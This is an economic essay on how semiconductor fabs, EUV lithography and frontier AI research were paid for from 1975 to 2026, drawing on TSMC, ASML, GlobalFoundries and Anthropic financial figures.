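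## How leading-edge fabs were paid for as their cost rose, 1975–2022

Chipmakers considered larger wafers because fabs had become so expensive. TSMC rejected the larger wafers but kept building leading-edge fabs, and by 2022 it was spending about $36 billion a year on plant and equipment. Ten customers accounted for 68% of its sales that year, and one, almost certainly Apple, for 23%. A few buyers therefore seem to have kept TSMC at the leading edge, but where they got their money also matters.

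### What a fab cost

Published fab costs cover different items and plants of different sizes, so comparing them over time gives only a rough idea of how costs rose.

| Date | Cost | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $3 million | Intel's first factory, equipment and development work | Moore |
| 1988 | About $200 million | A first-rate memory chip plant | Slomovic |
| 1997 | $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion | A plant starting 5,000 wafers a week | Moore |
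| Early 2000s | Low billions | A leading-edge fab | ICLE |
| 2018 | $7 billion | A leading-edge fab | Thompson and Spanuth |
| 2022 | About $20 billion | Average of two TSMC fabs in Arizona | TSMC |

From 1968 to 1997, the cost of a leading-edge fab grew by about 23% a year, a little faster than Rock's law. If the growth was steady, a fab cost around $13 million in 1975. From 1997 to 2022, the cost grew by about 12% a year, so it doubled roughly every six years instead of every three or four. Part of the slowdown is due to general inflation, which was much higher in the 1970s.

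Fabs also got bigger. TSMC expected its two Arizona fabs to cost about $40 billion and make 600,000 wafers a year, or about $67,000 per wafer of yearly capacity. The equivalent figure for Moore's 1997 plant is about $11,000, assuming it used the 200 mm wafers that were standard then and adjusting for their smaller area. So the cost of a fab rose sixteenfold in 25 years, but the cost per unit of capacity rose only about sixfold.

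Leading-edge fabs cost much more than fabs for older generations of chips. In 2022 TSMC was also building a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, for generations already several years old. The company estimated the cost at $8.6 billion for 55,000 wafers a month, or about $13,000 per wafer of yearly capacity. That is a fifth of the Arizona figure, although high American building costs may explain some of the gap.

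A new fab needs a manufacturing process, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate costs about as much to develop as the fab itself. TSMC's accounts suggest a similar or higher cost. The company began mass-producing 5 nm chips in 2020 and 3 nm chips in late 2022, and spent about $10 billion on research in 2021 and 2022 combined. That total is a crude measure of what one generation cost, because it also covered older processes, chip packaging and early work on 2 nm.

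### Eighteen times as many researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. These figures are the number of researchers that 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers around the world could have hired with their research spending, calculated by dividing that spending by the average income of American men with a college degree. Chip density kept doubling about every two years over this period, so each researcher's contribution fell about 18-fold, or about 7% a year.

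The estimated increase in chip research depends on which spending is counted. Companies such as IBM and Samsung also did research unrelated to chips, and even Intel's patents were mostly outside semiconductors by 2010. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the part of each firm's spending that matched its share of semiconductor patents, the increase was eightfold. A broader count of chipmakers' spending, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers, showed a 26-fold increase. Intel's research alone rose 347-fold, but that mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. The estimates would also be too high if the records missed research by early firms that later disappeared, which Bloom and colleagues tried to prevent by including companies such as Fairchild. The version of their article published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020 kept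 the estimate of an 18-fold increase.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that none of this is surprising. After about 25 doublings, a chip holds about 32 million times as many transistors as it did in the early 1970s, so the next doubling has to add about 32 million times as many as the first did, which is a much bigger job. That is a fair objection to calling ideas "harder to find", but a chipmaker has to pay for the extra researchers whether or not economists expected them.

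Bloom and colleagues also suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast partly because research grew so quickly. Chips were useful in so many products that firms had good reason to spend heavily on improving them, even as each extra researcher added less. If so, wide demand caused some of the 18-fold rise in research. An industry selling only to missile makers would probably have hired fewer researchers and shrunk its transistors more slowly.

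### How a foundry pools demand

Until the 1980s most leading chip companies both designed and made their chips. While fabs cost millions of dollars, Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments could each fill one with their own products. TSMC, founded in 1987, worked only as a foundry, making chips that other companies designed. According to ICLE, this became practical because design software was standardised and foundries began to give customers a kit describing exactly what their process could make. A designer in California could then prepare a chip for a factory in Taiwan without knowing the factory's secrets.

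The main advantage of a foundry is that many designers can share one fab. Suppose a plant and its process cost $7 billion each, following Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of an even split, and the plant processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years. To recover the $14 billion, the foundry has to charge about $4,700 above unit cost on each of the 3 million wafers. A designer that needs only 5,000 wafers a month would use 300,000 in that time. Even if it could build a plant a tenth of the size for a tenth of the price, it would still need the whole $7 billion process, which would cost more than $23,000 a wafer. By buying from the foundry, it pays only its share of the plant and process and doesn't have to raise the $14 billion itself.

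Sharing a factory among many customers also helps keep its machines busy. In its *Risk Management* report for 2013, TSMC warned that much of its operating cost was fixed because it owned most of its factories, so costs did not fall when orders did. In 2022 it made 12,698 products for 532 customers, and it credited this variety with smoothing demand. For example, orders for television chips might fall in a year when orders for car chips rise. A recession or a glut of unsold chips can still hit all the customers at once.

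A new process starts with low yields and an expensive, mostly empty plant, and many designers prefer to wait until others have found the problems. One customer with very large orders can fill the plant early, so the foundry learns faster and raises its yield, as Fairchild did with Apollo's orders. Customers that join later get a process that works better and often costs less.

Older fabs keep earning money. In 2014, chips of 28 nm and finer made up 42% of TSMC's wafer revenue, according to its *Letter to Shareholders*, so older generations brought in more than half. In 2022, chips of 7 nm and finer made up 53%, but the company still offered processes with features larger than 500 nm and ran six fabs for 200 mm wafers and one for 150 mm wafers. Past sales had already paid for much of that equipment, so more of the revenue from each new sale was available for other uses.

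TSMC spends much of this money on the next generation before the last one has paid back. In 2022 it was starting 3 nm production while preparing two sites in Taiwan for 2 nm, with volume production planned for 2025. TSMC warned in its 2017 annual report that it adds capacity based on forecasts, and that its results would suffer if revenue did not rise to match the extra cost.

### TSMC's figures

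The table combines five years of TSMC's revenue and spending with the customer shares from its annual reports. Amounts are in billions of New Taiwan dollars (about 30 to the US dollar).

| Year | Revenue | Research | Capital expenditure | Capital expenditure as share of revenue | Largest customer | Ten largest customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,031 | 86 | 316 | 31% | 22% | 68% |
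| 2019 | 1,070 | 91 | 460 | 43% | 23% | 71% |
| 2020 | 1,339 | 109 | 507 | 38% | 25% | 74% |
| 2021 | 1,587 | 125 | 839 | 53% | 26% | 71% |
| 2022 | 2,264 | 163 | 1,083 | 48% | 23% | 68% |
| Total | 7,291 | 574 | 3,205 | 44% | | |

Over the five years, TSMC spent 44% of its revenue on fabs and machines and about 8% on research. Its research spending nearly doubled but fell from 8.3% to 7.2% of revenue, because sales grew faster. An industry can keep raising its research spending steeply for a long time if its sales keep up.

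Sales did not cover all of this spending as it fell due. TSMC's capital expenditure exceeded its net profit by about NT$380 billion over the period, and it paid dividends as well. Depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment it had already bought, lowers profit without using cash, so cash from sales covered part of the gap. TSMC's total liabilities rose from about NT$410 billion at the end of 2018 to NT$2,000 billion at the end of 2022. These include unpaid bills as well as debt, but lenders clearly lent some of the money for new fabs.

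Governments had also started to help. TSMC made its foreign fabs conditional on "a necessary level of government support", and the Japanese government strongly supported the Kumamoto project. Sony's chip subsidiary and Denso, a maker of car parts, co-invested with TSMC in that project, which was for older generations of chips.

### Apple's part

TSMC does not name its large customers. TSMC's *Customer Trust*, part of its 2014 annual report, lists a "Customer A" that accounted for 22% of revenue in 2013 and 21% in 2014. Customer A was probably not Apple, because TSMC made its first Apple chip only in 2014. In 2015 two customers each accounted for 16% of revenue, according to TSMC. By 2017 the largest accounted for 22% and the second had dropped below 10%.

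TSMC's largest customer can be identified with more confidence for 2022, because Taipei Times (2023) reported that the industry widely believed it was Apple. The customer bought NT$529.6 billion of TSMC's products that year, which Taipei Times put at $17.3 billion, up from NT$405.4 billion in 2021. At TSMC's average gross margin of 59.6%, those purchases would have brought in about NT$316 billion of gross profit, almost twice TSMC's research budget. The profit was smaller if the customer negotiated lower prices, as a buyer that size may well have done.

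Apple's effect on a new generation is easiest to see in 2014, when Apple's first chip made by TSMC used the 20 nm process. According to StatementDog's transcript of TSMC's call with investors, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2014 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, 20 nm chips brought in very little revenue in the second quarter, 9% of the total in the third and 21% in the fourth, an increase TSMC called "unprecedented". TSMC's fourth-quarter sales were NT$222.5 billion, up 53% on a year earlier. 20 nm chips therefore brought in roughly NT$45 billion that quarter, equal to more than half of the increase in sales.

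TSMC moved quickly to the next generation. It told shareholders that 20 nm had laid the groundwork for its 16 nm process, which it was already making in trial quantities, and it planned to spend $11.5 billion to $12 billion on plant and equipment in 2015. An anchor customer thus helped pay for one generation and made the next less risky. But TSMC did not depend on Apple alone for money. Its largest customer never bought more than 26% of its output in any year from 2015 to 2022, and in 2022 sales to everyone else grew by 47%, faster than sales to the largest customer. The 522 customers outside the top ten bought about NT$720 billion that year, more than four times what TSMC spent on research.

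TSMC warned in its 2022 report that losing one of its top customers could hurt its results. It attributed its customer concentration to mergers between customers and to the move towards mobile devices and high-performance computing, where only a limited number of customers had succeeded. TSMC's later figures show that its largest customer's share stayed between 22% and 25% through 2024.

### Why GlobalFoundries stopped

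In August 2018 the American foundry GlobalFoundries put its 7 nm process on hold indefinitely and cut 5% of its staff. Its chief technologist, Gary Patton, said the reasons were commercial and the process had no technical problem. Shilov and Cutress (2018) go through the financial calculations in *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*.

GlobalFoundries had one leading-edge fab, which could start 60,000 wafers a month and was already full of 14 nm chips. The company had never planned to be one of the largest producers of 7 nm chips. Suppose the new process cost $3 billion to develop and GlobalFoundries used a third of the fab for it, or 20,000 wafers a month. Over three years, development would cost about $4,200 per wafer, compared with about $830 for a rival making 100,000 wafers a month. GlobalFoundries would have lost money if it matched its rivals' prices, and charging more would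 have driven customers away.

Another fab would have solved that problem, but building one or extending the existing one, and developing another generation or two, would have cost a further $10 billion to $15 billion. That was about two years of sales for GlobalFoundries, which sold $6.2 billion in 2017, and less than half a year's for TSMC, which sold around $33 billion.

GlobalFoundries could not offer 7 nm and then stop. Designers spend heavily to adapt their chips to a foundry's process and would have asked what came next, so promising 7 nm in practice meant promising 5 nm and 3 nm as well. Later versions of the 7 nm process also needed EUV. GlobalFoundries had already installed two EUV machines, and on the day it announced that it was dropping 7 nm, it had not decided what to do with them.

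GlobalFoundries had also lost its longtime main customer at the leading edge, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which had designed its first 7 nm product for TSMC's process from the start. Taipei Times reported that AMD was thought to be TSMC's second-largest customer in 2022. Thompson and Spanuth argue that exits helped the remaining firms pay for rising costs, and AMD's move to TSMC was one way this happened. IBM had left earlier, handing GlobalFoundries two fabs and its development teams.

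A rich backer was not enough to prevent this. Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi state investment company that owned GlobalFoundries, had put in well over $20 billion in ten years, more than ten times what ASML's three customers promised for research. It would have had to provide most of the next $10 billion to $15 billion, but it now wanted a return on its investments and had no use for the chips itself. Mubadala is therefore an imperfect guide to what a government buyer would do, since a missile programme that needed the chips might have kept paying.

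The economics may not be the whole explanation. GlobalFoundries had never been first to market with a new generation, had licensed its 14 nm process from Samsung and had not made a profit under its previous chief executive. Its 7 nm schedule had also slipped, and Patton had an obvious reason to play down technical trouble. A better-run company of the same size might have lasted longer, though it would have faced the same cost per wafer.

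Designers' costs were rising too. GlobalFoundries' announcement (2018) quoted Samuel Wang of the research firm Gartner as saying that fewer customers could afford to move to 7 nm and beyond. The benefit of moving had also shrunk. The magazine Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, shows that the cost per transistor stopped falling at 28 nm in 2011 and later rose to about its 2005 level. A company making a cheap chip no longer saved money by moving to a finer generation. Companies that still moved needed the speed or the lower power consumption, and customers who would pay for it.

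*And Then There Were Three* (McLellan, 2018) lists TSMC and Samsung as the only 7 nm foundries, and Intel and Samsung as the only companies still making leading-edge processors of their own design. GlobalFoundries kept its 14 nm business and expected most of the industry's revenue in 2022 to come from chips of 12 nm or larger, so a company could leave the leading edge and still have a large market.

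### Whose money it was

TSMC relied on a few large customers, but their demand for chips depended mostly on demand for their own products. In 2013 TSMC said the "vast majority" of its revenue came from customers whose products were phones and other communication devices, personal computers, consumer electronics and industrial goods. Apple paid TSMC out of what hundreds of millions of people paid for its phones, tablets and computers, so each buyer covered a small part of the cost of the fabs. Apple's bill from TSMC in 2022 was $17.3 billion, or about $58 a device if, for illustration, Apple sold 300 million devices.

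Apple still took a risk by promising TSMC orders before its own customers had seen the phones, since it would have had to absorb the loss if the phones had failed. This let TSMC plan around one large buyer instead of millions of small ones, but the arrangement depended on the public eventually buying the phones.

Device sales and TSMC's revenue did not always move together, which is a problem for the view that the public's purchases paid for the fabs directly. By TSMC's estimates, worldwide smartphone shipments fell by 11% in 2022, and so did combined shipments of computers, servers and similar equipment. Yet TSMC's revenue rose by a third in US dollars that year, and its sales to its largest customer rose by about 22%.

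The link between chip sales and demand for devices and services may only have been delayed. Each new device contained more silicon, foundries were winning work from companies that had made their own chips, and the electronics industry had built up large stocks during the pandemic. Customers began running those stocks down in the second half of 2022, and TSMC expected the correction to last into 2023. Several years of rising chip sales while people bought fewer devices and services would be much harder to explain this way.

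Apple's 23% share is for TSMC as a whole, and its share of the newest generation in the first months was probably far higher. If Apple bought nearly all of that generation, and would have paid several times the price even without a mass market, then the leading edge depended on one buyer's willingness to pay. Apple's price negotiations and contracts with TSMC would show whether it did, but neither company publishes them.

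Finally, some buyers used the chips themselves. Taipei Times (2018) attributed TSMC's record 2017 profit partly to machines for mining cryptocurrency. Miners' demand depended on the price of the coins and had little to do with phone buyers. Data centre operators are a larger case, and TSMC reported in 2022 that they were still upgrading while consumers cut back. Many of these operators sell computing or advertising to millions of customers, so the public ultimately pays there too. A company that bought leading-edge chips out of its reserves for years, before many people paid for what the chips did, would support the narrow-demand argument.

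## AI chip demand pays for fabs and lithography, 2023–2026

In 2025 Nvidia, which designs the processors that most AI companies use to train and run their models, overtook Apple as TSMC's largest customer. Its purchases more than doubled in a year, to NT$726.9 billion ($23.2 billion). Nvidia sells most of its processors to data centre operators, so the money for new fabs, which once came mostly from phone buyers, increasingly comes from companies investing in AI. It is uncertain whether those companies can keep spending, so the chip industry's recent success is limited evidence about relying on a few large buyers.

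### From phones to data centres

TSMC still doesn't name its customers. According to a Taiwan News article copied on SemiWiki, reporters took "client A" to be Nvidia because Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said his company was now TSMC's largest customer. Asia Business Daily's *Driven by Surging Demand for AI GPUs* (2026) also identifies client A as Nvidia. The table does the same, and assumes that Apple was the largest customer before 2025 and the second largest that year. Amounts are in billions of New Taiwan dollars.

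| Year | Revenue | Research | Research as share of revenue | Apple | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,162 | 182 | 8.4% | 547 (25%) | under 216 (under 10%) |
| 2024 | 2,894 | 204 | 7.1% | 624 (22%) | 352 (12%) |
| 2025 | 3,809 | 246 | 6.5% | 645 (17%) | 727 (19%) |

Nvidia's purchases from TSMC more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. The increase may have been even larger, because the 2023 figure is an upper limit. TSMC lists customers individually only when they account for at least 10% of its revenue. In 2025, TSMC's total revenue rose by NT$915 billion. Nvidia accounted for 41% of that increase and Apple for about 2%.

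Sales by product type suggest a bigger role for AI. TSMC earned 58% of its 2025 revenue from high-performance computing and 29% from smartphones. According to TSMC, high-performance computing revenue grew 48% that year and smartphone revenue grew 11%. High-performance computing therefore accounted for roughly NT$716 billion, or 78%, of the increase in TSMC's total revenue. But TSMC's category includes personal computers, tablets, game consoles and base stations as well as AI servers. AI's share of the growth was probably between 41% and 78%.

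By the usual measure, TSMC depends less on one buyer than it did. Its largest customer's share of revenue fell from 25% in 2023 to 19% in 2025, while the two largest together stayed at 36%. Apple and Nvidia also sell to different customers, so demand for phones and AI processors need not fall together. But the ten largest customers' share rose from 70% in 2023 to 76% in 2024, the highest since at least 2018, according to TSMC. Several of those ten probably sell AI chips to the same few data centre operators as Nvidia does. If those operators cut their budgets, TSMC could lose orders from several large customers at once, and customers' shares of revenue don't measure that risk.

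Research has become easier for TSMC to afford because its revenue rose 76% between 2023 and 2025, while its research spending rose 35%. At TSMC's average gross margin for 2025, Nvidia's purchases alone would have brought in about NT$435 billion of gross profit, or 1.8 times the research budget.

TSMC's capital expenditure has grown faster than its research spending. It was about $30 billion in 2024 and about $41 billion in 2025, around a third of revenue, compared with 44% over 2018–2022. Belcourt's *Concerns & Risks*, an anonymous page for investors, gives TSMC's planned spending for 2026 as $52 billion to $56 billion. The range is only a rough guide, given the anonymous source and because TSMC may have changed its plan since.

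### ASML sells out years ahead

TSMC spends part of that money on ASML's machines, and memory makers have been buying even more eagerly. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2026 were €11.66 billion, up 55% on a year earlier, and its gross margin was 57.5%. Its gross profit for those three months, about €6.7 billion, was more than the €5.4 billion it spent on research from 2013 to 2017, when its customers were helping to pay for it. By 2024, ASML was spending €4.3 billion a year on research, about 15% of sales.

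ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, about 36% more than in 2025. Buyers in Taiwan accounted for 32% of its equipment sales in the third quarter and buyers in South Korea for 31%. The main customers are TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, so those three companies probably bought more than half of the equipment. Their exact share is uncertain because the American memory maker Micron also has fabs in Taiwan, and both Korean companies have fabs in China.

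Memory makers accounted for 46% of equipment sales that quarter, and ASML expects its sales to them to rise by about 75% over the year. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, a premium form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones. Its chips are stacked and placed next to the processor so that data moves between them quickly. Garg (2026), in *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*, reports that SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment by the end of 2027. At ASML's recent average margin, those purchases would bring in about €4.1 billion of gross profit, about three times what Intel, TSMC and Samsung together promised for research in 2012.

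Consumers also pay for some of this. Memory makers have moved production from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory, which has made ordinary DRAM scarcer. TSMC expected smartphone and personal computer sales to fall in 2026, and blamed memory shortages and higher prices for the weakness in phones. People who pay more for a phone because of AI demand help memory makers buy new machines, even if they never use an AI product. That extra money depends on the shortage, and would stop if AI companies stopped buying.

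In September 2026 Reuters reported that ASML's standard EUV machines, at about $200 million each, were "all but sold out through 2027". Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said a large customer had recently asked for more machines, sooner. A month later ASML said it could not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). In July it had planned to raise capacity by 30% in each of those years, or 69% in all, but its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, now said this would not be enough. Some customers wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030.

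Orders placed that far ahead can overstate demand, because buyers have a reason to reserve early and ask for more than they need when machines are scarce. Still, chipmakers are building the factories to put the machines in, which is a more expensive commitment than a reservation.

CNA's list of ASML customers with expansion plans includes a newcomer, Elon Musk's Terafab. If Terafab makes chips mainly for Musk's own companies, it will be closer to a pure case of narrow demand than TSMC or Samsung.

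### A $400 million machine

ASML developed High-NA EUV before AI chips became the main source of growth, and it shipped the first machine in 2023. These machines have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.55, compared with 0.33 on standard EUV machines. At the same wavelength, this lowers the theoretical limit on line width from about 10 nanometres to about 6.

Chipmakers accepted that the High-NA machine printed finer lines but doubted that it was worth twice the price when they could expose a layer several times on a standard machine instead. Suppose both machines run for 40,000 hours over their lives and print 125 wafers an hour, as in the earlier example. A $200 million machine then costs $40 per exposure and a $400 million one costs $80. TrendForce's *The Race to 2028* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that standard EUV needs four patterning steps for the features of a 2-nanometre-class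 chip and that High-NA could halve the number. Four exposures at $40 and two at $80 both cost $160. On these assumptions the more expensive machine saves nothing on lithography, so the benefit has to come from the coating, etching and inspection that chipmakers can skip.

The price gap between standard and High-NA machines may be narrowing. ASML earned about $4.6 billion from 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026, or about $270 million each. If a standard machine costs that much, the four exposures cost $216, and High-NA is a quarter cheaper. The comparison is rough because the newest standard machines also print faster.

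High-NA has another drawback for makers of large chips. With the industry's current 6-inch photomasks, it can print only about half as much area per exposure as a standard machine. Choi (2026), in *SK hynix*, explains that this could lower productivity for large chips, and AI processors are among the largest. A designer can keep the chip within the smaller area, or the chipmaker can print two halves and join them, which is called stitching. Memory chips are small enough to avoid the problem, which Fouquet gave as the reason memory makers could adopt the machine more easily.

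Intel began using standard EUV in production years after Samsung and TSMC, but it got the first commercial High-NA system, which it and ASML finished installing at Intel's research site in Oregon in 2024. By July 2026 Intel was using High-NA machines in volume production for some layers of some of its Panther Lake processors and shipping the chips to customers, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel had approved those layers for both kinds of machine, with the same yield, so it could have made the chips without High-NA. In September ASML (2026) and Intel announced that Intel had processed more than a million wafers. That total includes testing and research, so it doesn't show how many wafers went into products.

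TSMC was the most sceptical of the large chipmakers about High-NA lithography. In September 2025 Asia Business Daily's *Exposure Equipment That Enhances Microchip Performance* reported that TSMC would not use it for its 1.4-nanometre process, for economic reasons. In April 2026 TSMC presented two further processes, due in 2028 and 2029, that also use only standard EUV, according to Techzine's *TSMC* (2026). Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, credited its researchers with getting more out of the existing machines. TSMC nevertheless kept the option open, and its engineers began developing High-NA lithography in 2025, according to its report to shareholders for that year.

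On 8 September 2026 TSMC gave a date, as did Samsung and SK Hynix. Some press reports do not clearly distinguish "by" a given year from "from" that year, so the table uses the companies' own statements. SK Hynix's statement comes from its press release, as Choi reported it.

| Company | Planned or actual use of High-NA in volume production | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Some layers of some Panther Lake processors | In use by July 2026 |
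| Samsung | DRAM | By 2028 |
| SK Hynix | DRAM | By 2028 (an aim) |
| TSMC | Advanced processes | From 2030 |
| Micron | Not announced | None |

TSMC's announcement with ASML (2026) is a limited reversal, because High-NA use starts in 2030 and the processes due in 2028 and 2029 will stay on standard machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* names the later A10 and A11 processes as the most likely to use High-NA machines. TSMC expects the number of High-NA layers to rise after that, mainly because AI chips need more complex transistors. If so, AI demand is the company's stated reason for eventually buying a machine it had long considered too expensive.

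These dates are plans, and the companies can change them. In 2012 TSMC publicly asked for equipment for 450 mm wafers and then refused to go ahead. Each chipmaker can adopt High-NA at its own pace with the wafers and masks it already uses, an advantage over the 450 mm project. The larger 12-inch masks that TSMC and ASML want will need more cooperation. The two companies aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. In a statement with ASML (2026), Samsung agreed to join. SK Hynix is considering it, and Intel says it has been promoting larger masks for more than three years.

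ASML paid for most of High-NA's development out of its ordinary sales and carried the risk for years. Some experts had wondered whether enough chipmakers would buy the machine to justify the cost. Jos Versteeg, an analyst quoted by Reuters, never doubted they would "because there was no alternative". That may be too simple, since TSMC found an alternative for several generations, but because ASML has a monopoly, that alternative was to buy more of ASML's older machines.

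### Prepayments and government money

Some of TSMC's customers pay it in advance. TSMC later refunds such payments or deducts them from the customers' bills, according to terms from its 2024 report quoted by TechSoda, a newsletter on Taiwan's technology industry. The payments therefore work like loans. They help TSMC build sooner, but customers don't pay more for their chips in the end, and the terms don't reserve the money for research.

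Chipmakers are also getting longer commitments. Fouquet said in October 2026 that ASML's largest leading-edge customers had an "increasing number of long-term commitments" from their own customers, which had convinced them that demand would exceed supply through at least 2028. Such commitments can range from a large deposit to a signed forecast. How much risk the buyers have taken on depends on the cancellation penalties, which the companies rarely disclose.

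Intel has been looking for a large outside customer for 14A, the process after the one that makes Panther Lake. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it could not win one. Intel's own products can no longer comfortably cover the cost of a new generation, a problem GlobalFoundries also had in 2018. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that Intel planned to use High-NA for 14A, with full-scale production starting in 2027 and larger volumes in 2028. In its two announcements with ASML in 2026, Intel named only its own processors as High-NA products, and in the July one it left the machine's use in later processes to "customer needs". Intel proved the machine could work in a factory, but it may therefore need other companies' orders to make full use of it.

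In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 10% of Intel, at $20.47 a share, which made it one of the company's largest shareholders. The money came from grants that the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, so the deal gave taxpayers shares without adding much to Intel's budget. A month later Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares. Intel kept the proceeds, whereas ASML in 2012 passed its customers' share money on to its other shareholders. Intel's foundry also needs orders, but neither investor promised to buy chips made on its 14A process.

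The US government has also returned to funding EUV light sources. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, an American start-up, in return for shares. xLight wants to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator instead of a laser fired at tin droplets. One accelerator could supply several lithography machines with more light than they get today, which would let them print more wafers an hour. The sum is close to the $130 million in cash that chipmakers promised the national laboratories in 1997, though a dollar now buys roughly half as much. The $150 million is enough for a prototype, but the history of ASML's light source suggests that the later steps cost far more.

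New York State is also in a $10 billion partnership with IBM, Micron, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron that backs a High-NA research centre in Albany, where the 450 mm consortium worked.

China's programme is the closest parallel to the missile buyers of the 1960s. Export controls stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China, but Chinese purchases of older types still made up 23% of its equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. In December 2025, Reuters reported that engineers, including some formerly at ASML, had finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

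Beijing wants the machines for national security and independence, so it can keep paying even if no Chinese company could make a profit with them. This is evidence that a government will fund expensive research for its own use, but there is no evidence yet that the effort has succeeded, and its total cost is unknown. Javier Correonero, an analyst at Morningstar, told Reuters in September 2026 that fears of Chinese and Japanese rivals almost catching up with ASML were "misinformation". He was speaking of lithography in general, and China could still succeed slowly and at great cost without contradicting him.

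### Counting the same money twice

The chip industry's sales, profits and research are all rising, and customers are asking for machines years ahead. AI companies and data centre operators supply much of the money. Their spending on processors is revenue for Nvidia, which pays part of it to TSMC and memory makers, and part of that reaches ASML. The industry now looks like a very good precedent for funding research with demand from a few large buyers, but ASML's order book is not independent evidence that AI spending can last, because it depends on that spending.

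Chipmakers' decisions to build are some evidence about future AI demand, because these companies have seen several slumps and lose billions if they overbuild. TSMC was cautious enough to hold off on High-NA for years. But by Fouquet's account, chipmakers rely on their customers' commitments, and those customers rely on their own forecasts of AI revenue. Each company may be careful and still repeat the same mistake, because none has a separate source of information about what people will eventually pay for AI. Whether the AI laboratories' own income justifies the forecasts can't be judged from chip sales.

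Some suppliers also invest in AI laboratories. ASML owns shares in Mistral AI, a French AI laboratory, and a rise in their estimated value added about €510 million to its profit in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the total. Samsung jointly led a €3 billion funding round for Mistral, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, ASML expand partnership to introduce next-gen lithography by 2028*. These sums are small beside what the industry earns from AI chips, but a few suppliers now help finance the kind of company whose spending supports their sales, and their profits partly depend on how investors value AI laboratories.

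The chip cases from before 2023 don't have this problem, since phone and computer buyers paid for EUV before AI data centres mattered much. Phones and computers also remain a large market, which suggests that a fall in AI spending would threaten new fabs more than research. If TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing had been half as large in 2025, its total revenue would have been about NT$2,700 billion, still more than in 2022. Its actual research budget would have taken 9% of that instead of 6.5%, which it could have afforded. Capital expenditure of $54 billion, the middle of the range planned for 2026, would have taken over 60% of revenue, a larger share than in any year from 2018 to 2022. TSMC would probably have kept its researchers and postponed its fabs, and ASML would have been among the first suppliers to lose orders.

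## What frontier AI research costs and who pays for it, 2023–2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) is the best evidence on the cost of frontier AI research. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, filed this prospectus on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and amended it a week later to add third-quarter figures. Its revenue covered 96% of its operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, up from 36% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, when investors paid most of the costs.

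OpenAI has put off its own stock market listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from accounts that a journalist obtained, executives' statements and outside estimates, so they are less certain than Anthropic's.

### What Anthropic spends its money on

A final training run is the long computation that produces a model a company releases. Companies also use computing for experiments, failed runs and testing new methods. Staff are another research cost. Once a model is finished, the cost of serving users is the computing the company pays for each time someone uses it.

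In the earlier formula, N × (p − c) ≥ K + R, c is the unit cost of serving, and R covers training, experiments and research staff. Cloud companies pay most of the capital cost K, since they own the data centres, and recover their money through rent.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) splits Anthropic's computing bill between these uses. The table combines that split with the company's revenue and operating loss, in billions of dollars. "Everything else" is the total minus the other costs.

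| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Sales, marketing and fees to partners | 0.12 | 3.2 |
| Computing for training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Everything else, including most staff (at most) | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, while its computing for research grew almost fivefold and its serving costs 2.3-fold. Serving took only 15 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2026, so each extra sale left a lot of money for research. That margin may make the business look better than it is, because Anthropic had too little computing to meet demand and so had little reason to cut its prices.

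Anthropic does not separate final training runs from its other research computing. It manages all its computing as one pool and moves capacity to where it expects the most benefit, so the $5.93 billion can't be divided among particular models. AI laboratories also differ from chipmakers in that they can use the same machines for research one day and to serve customers the next.

The available figures give only an upper limit for Anthropic's staff costs. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), up about 170% in a year. If all of the $5.5 billion in "everything else" had gone to staff, it would have come to roughly $1 million per employee for half a year. The true figure is lower, because the item also includes costs such as offices and legal work. Anthropic therefore spent more on research computing than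 on all its researchers. The two costs are also becoming harder to separate, because Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September, by the company's count, and the computing for that work falls under internal use.

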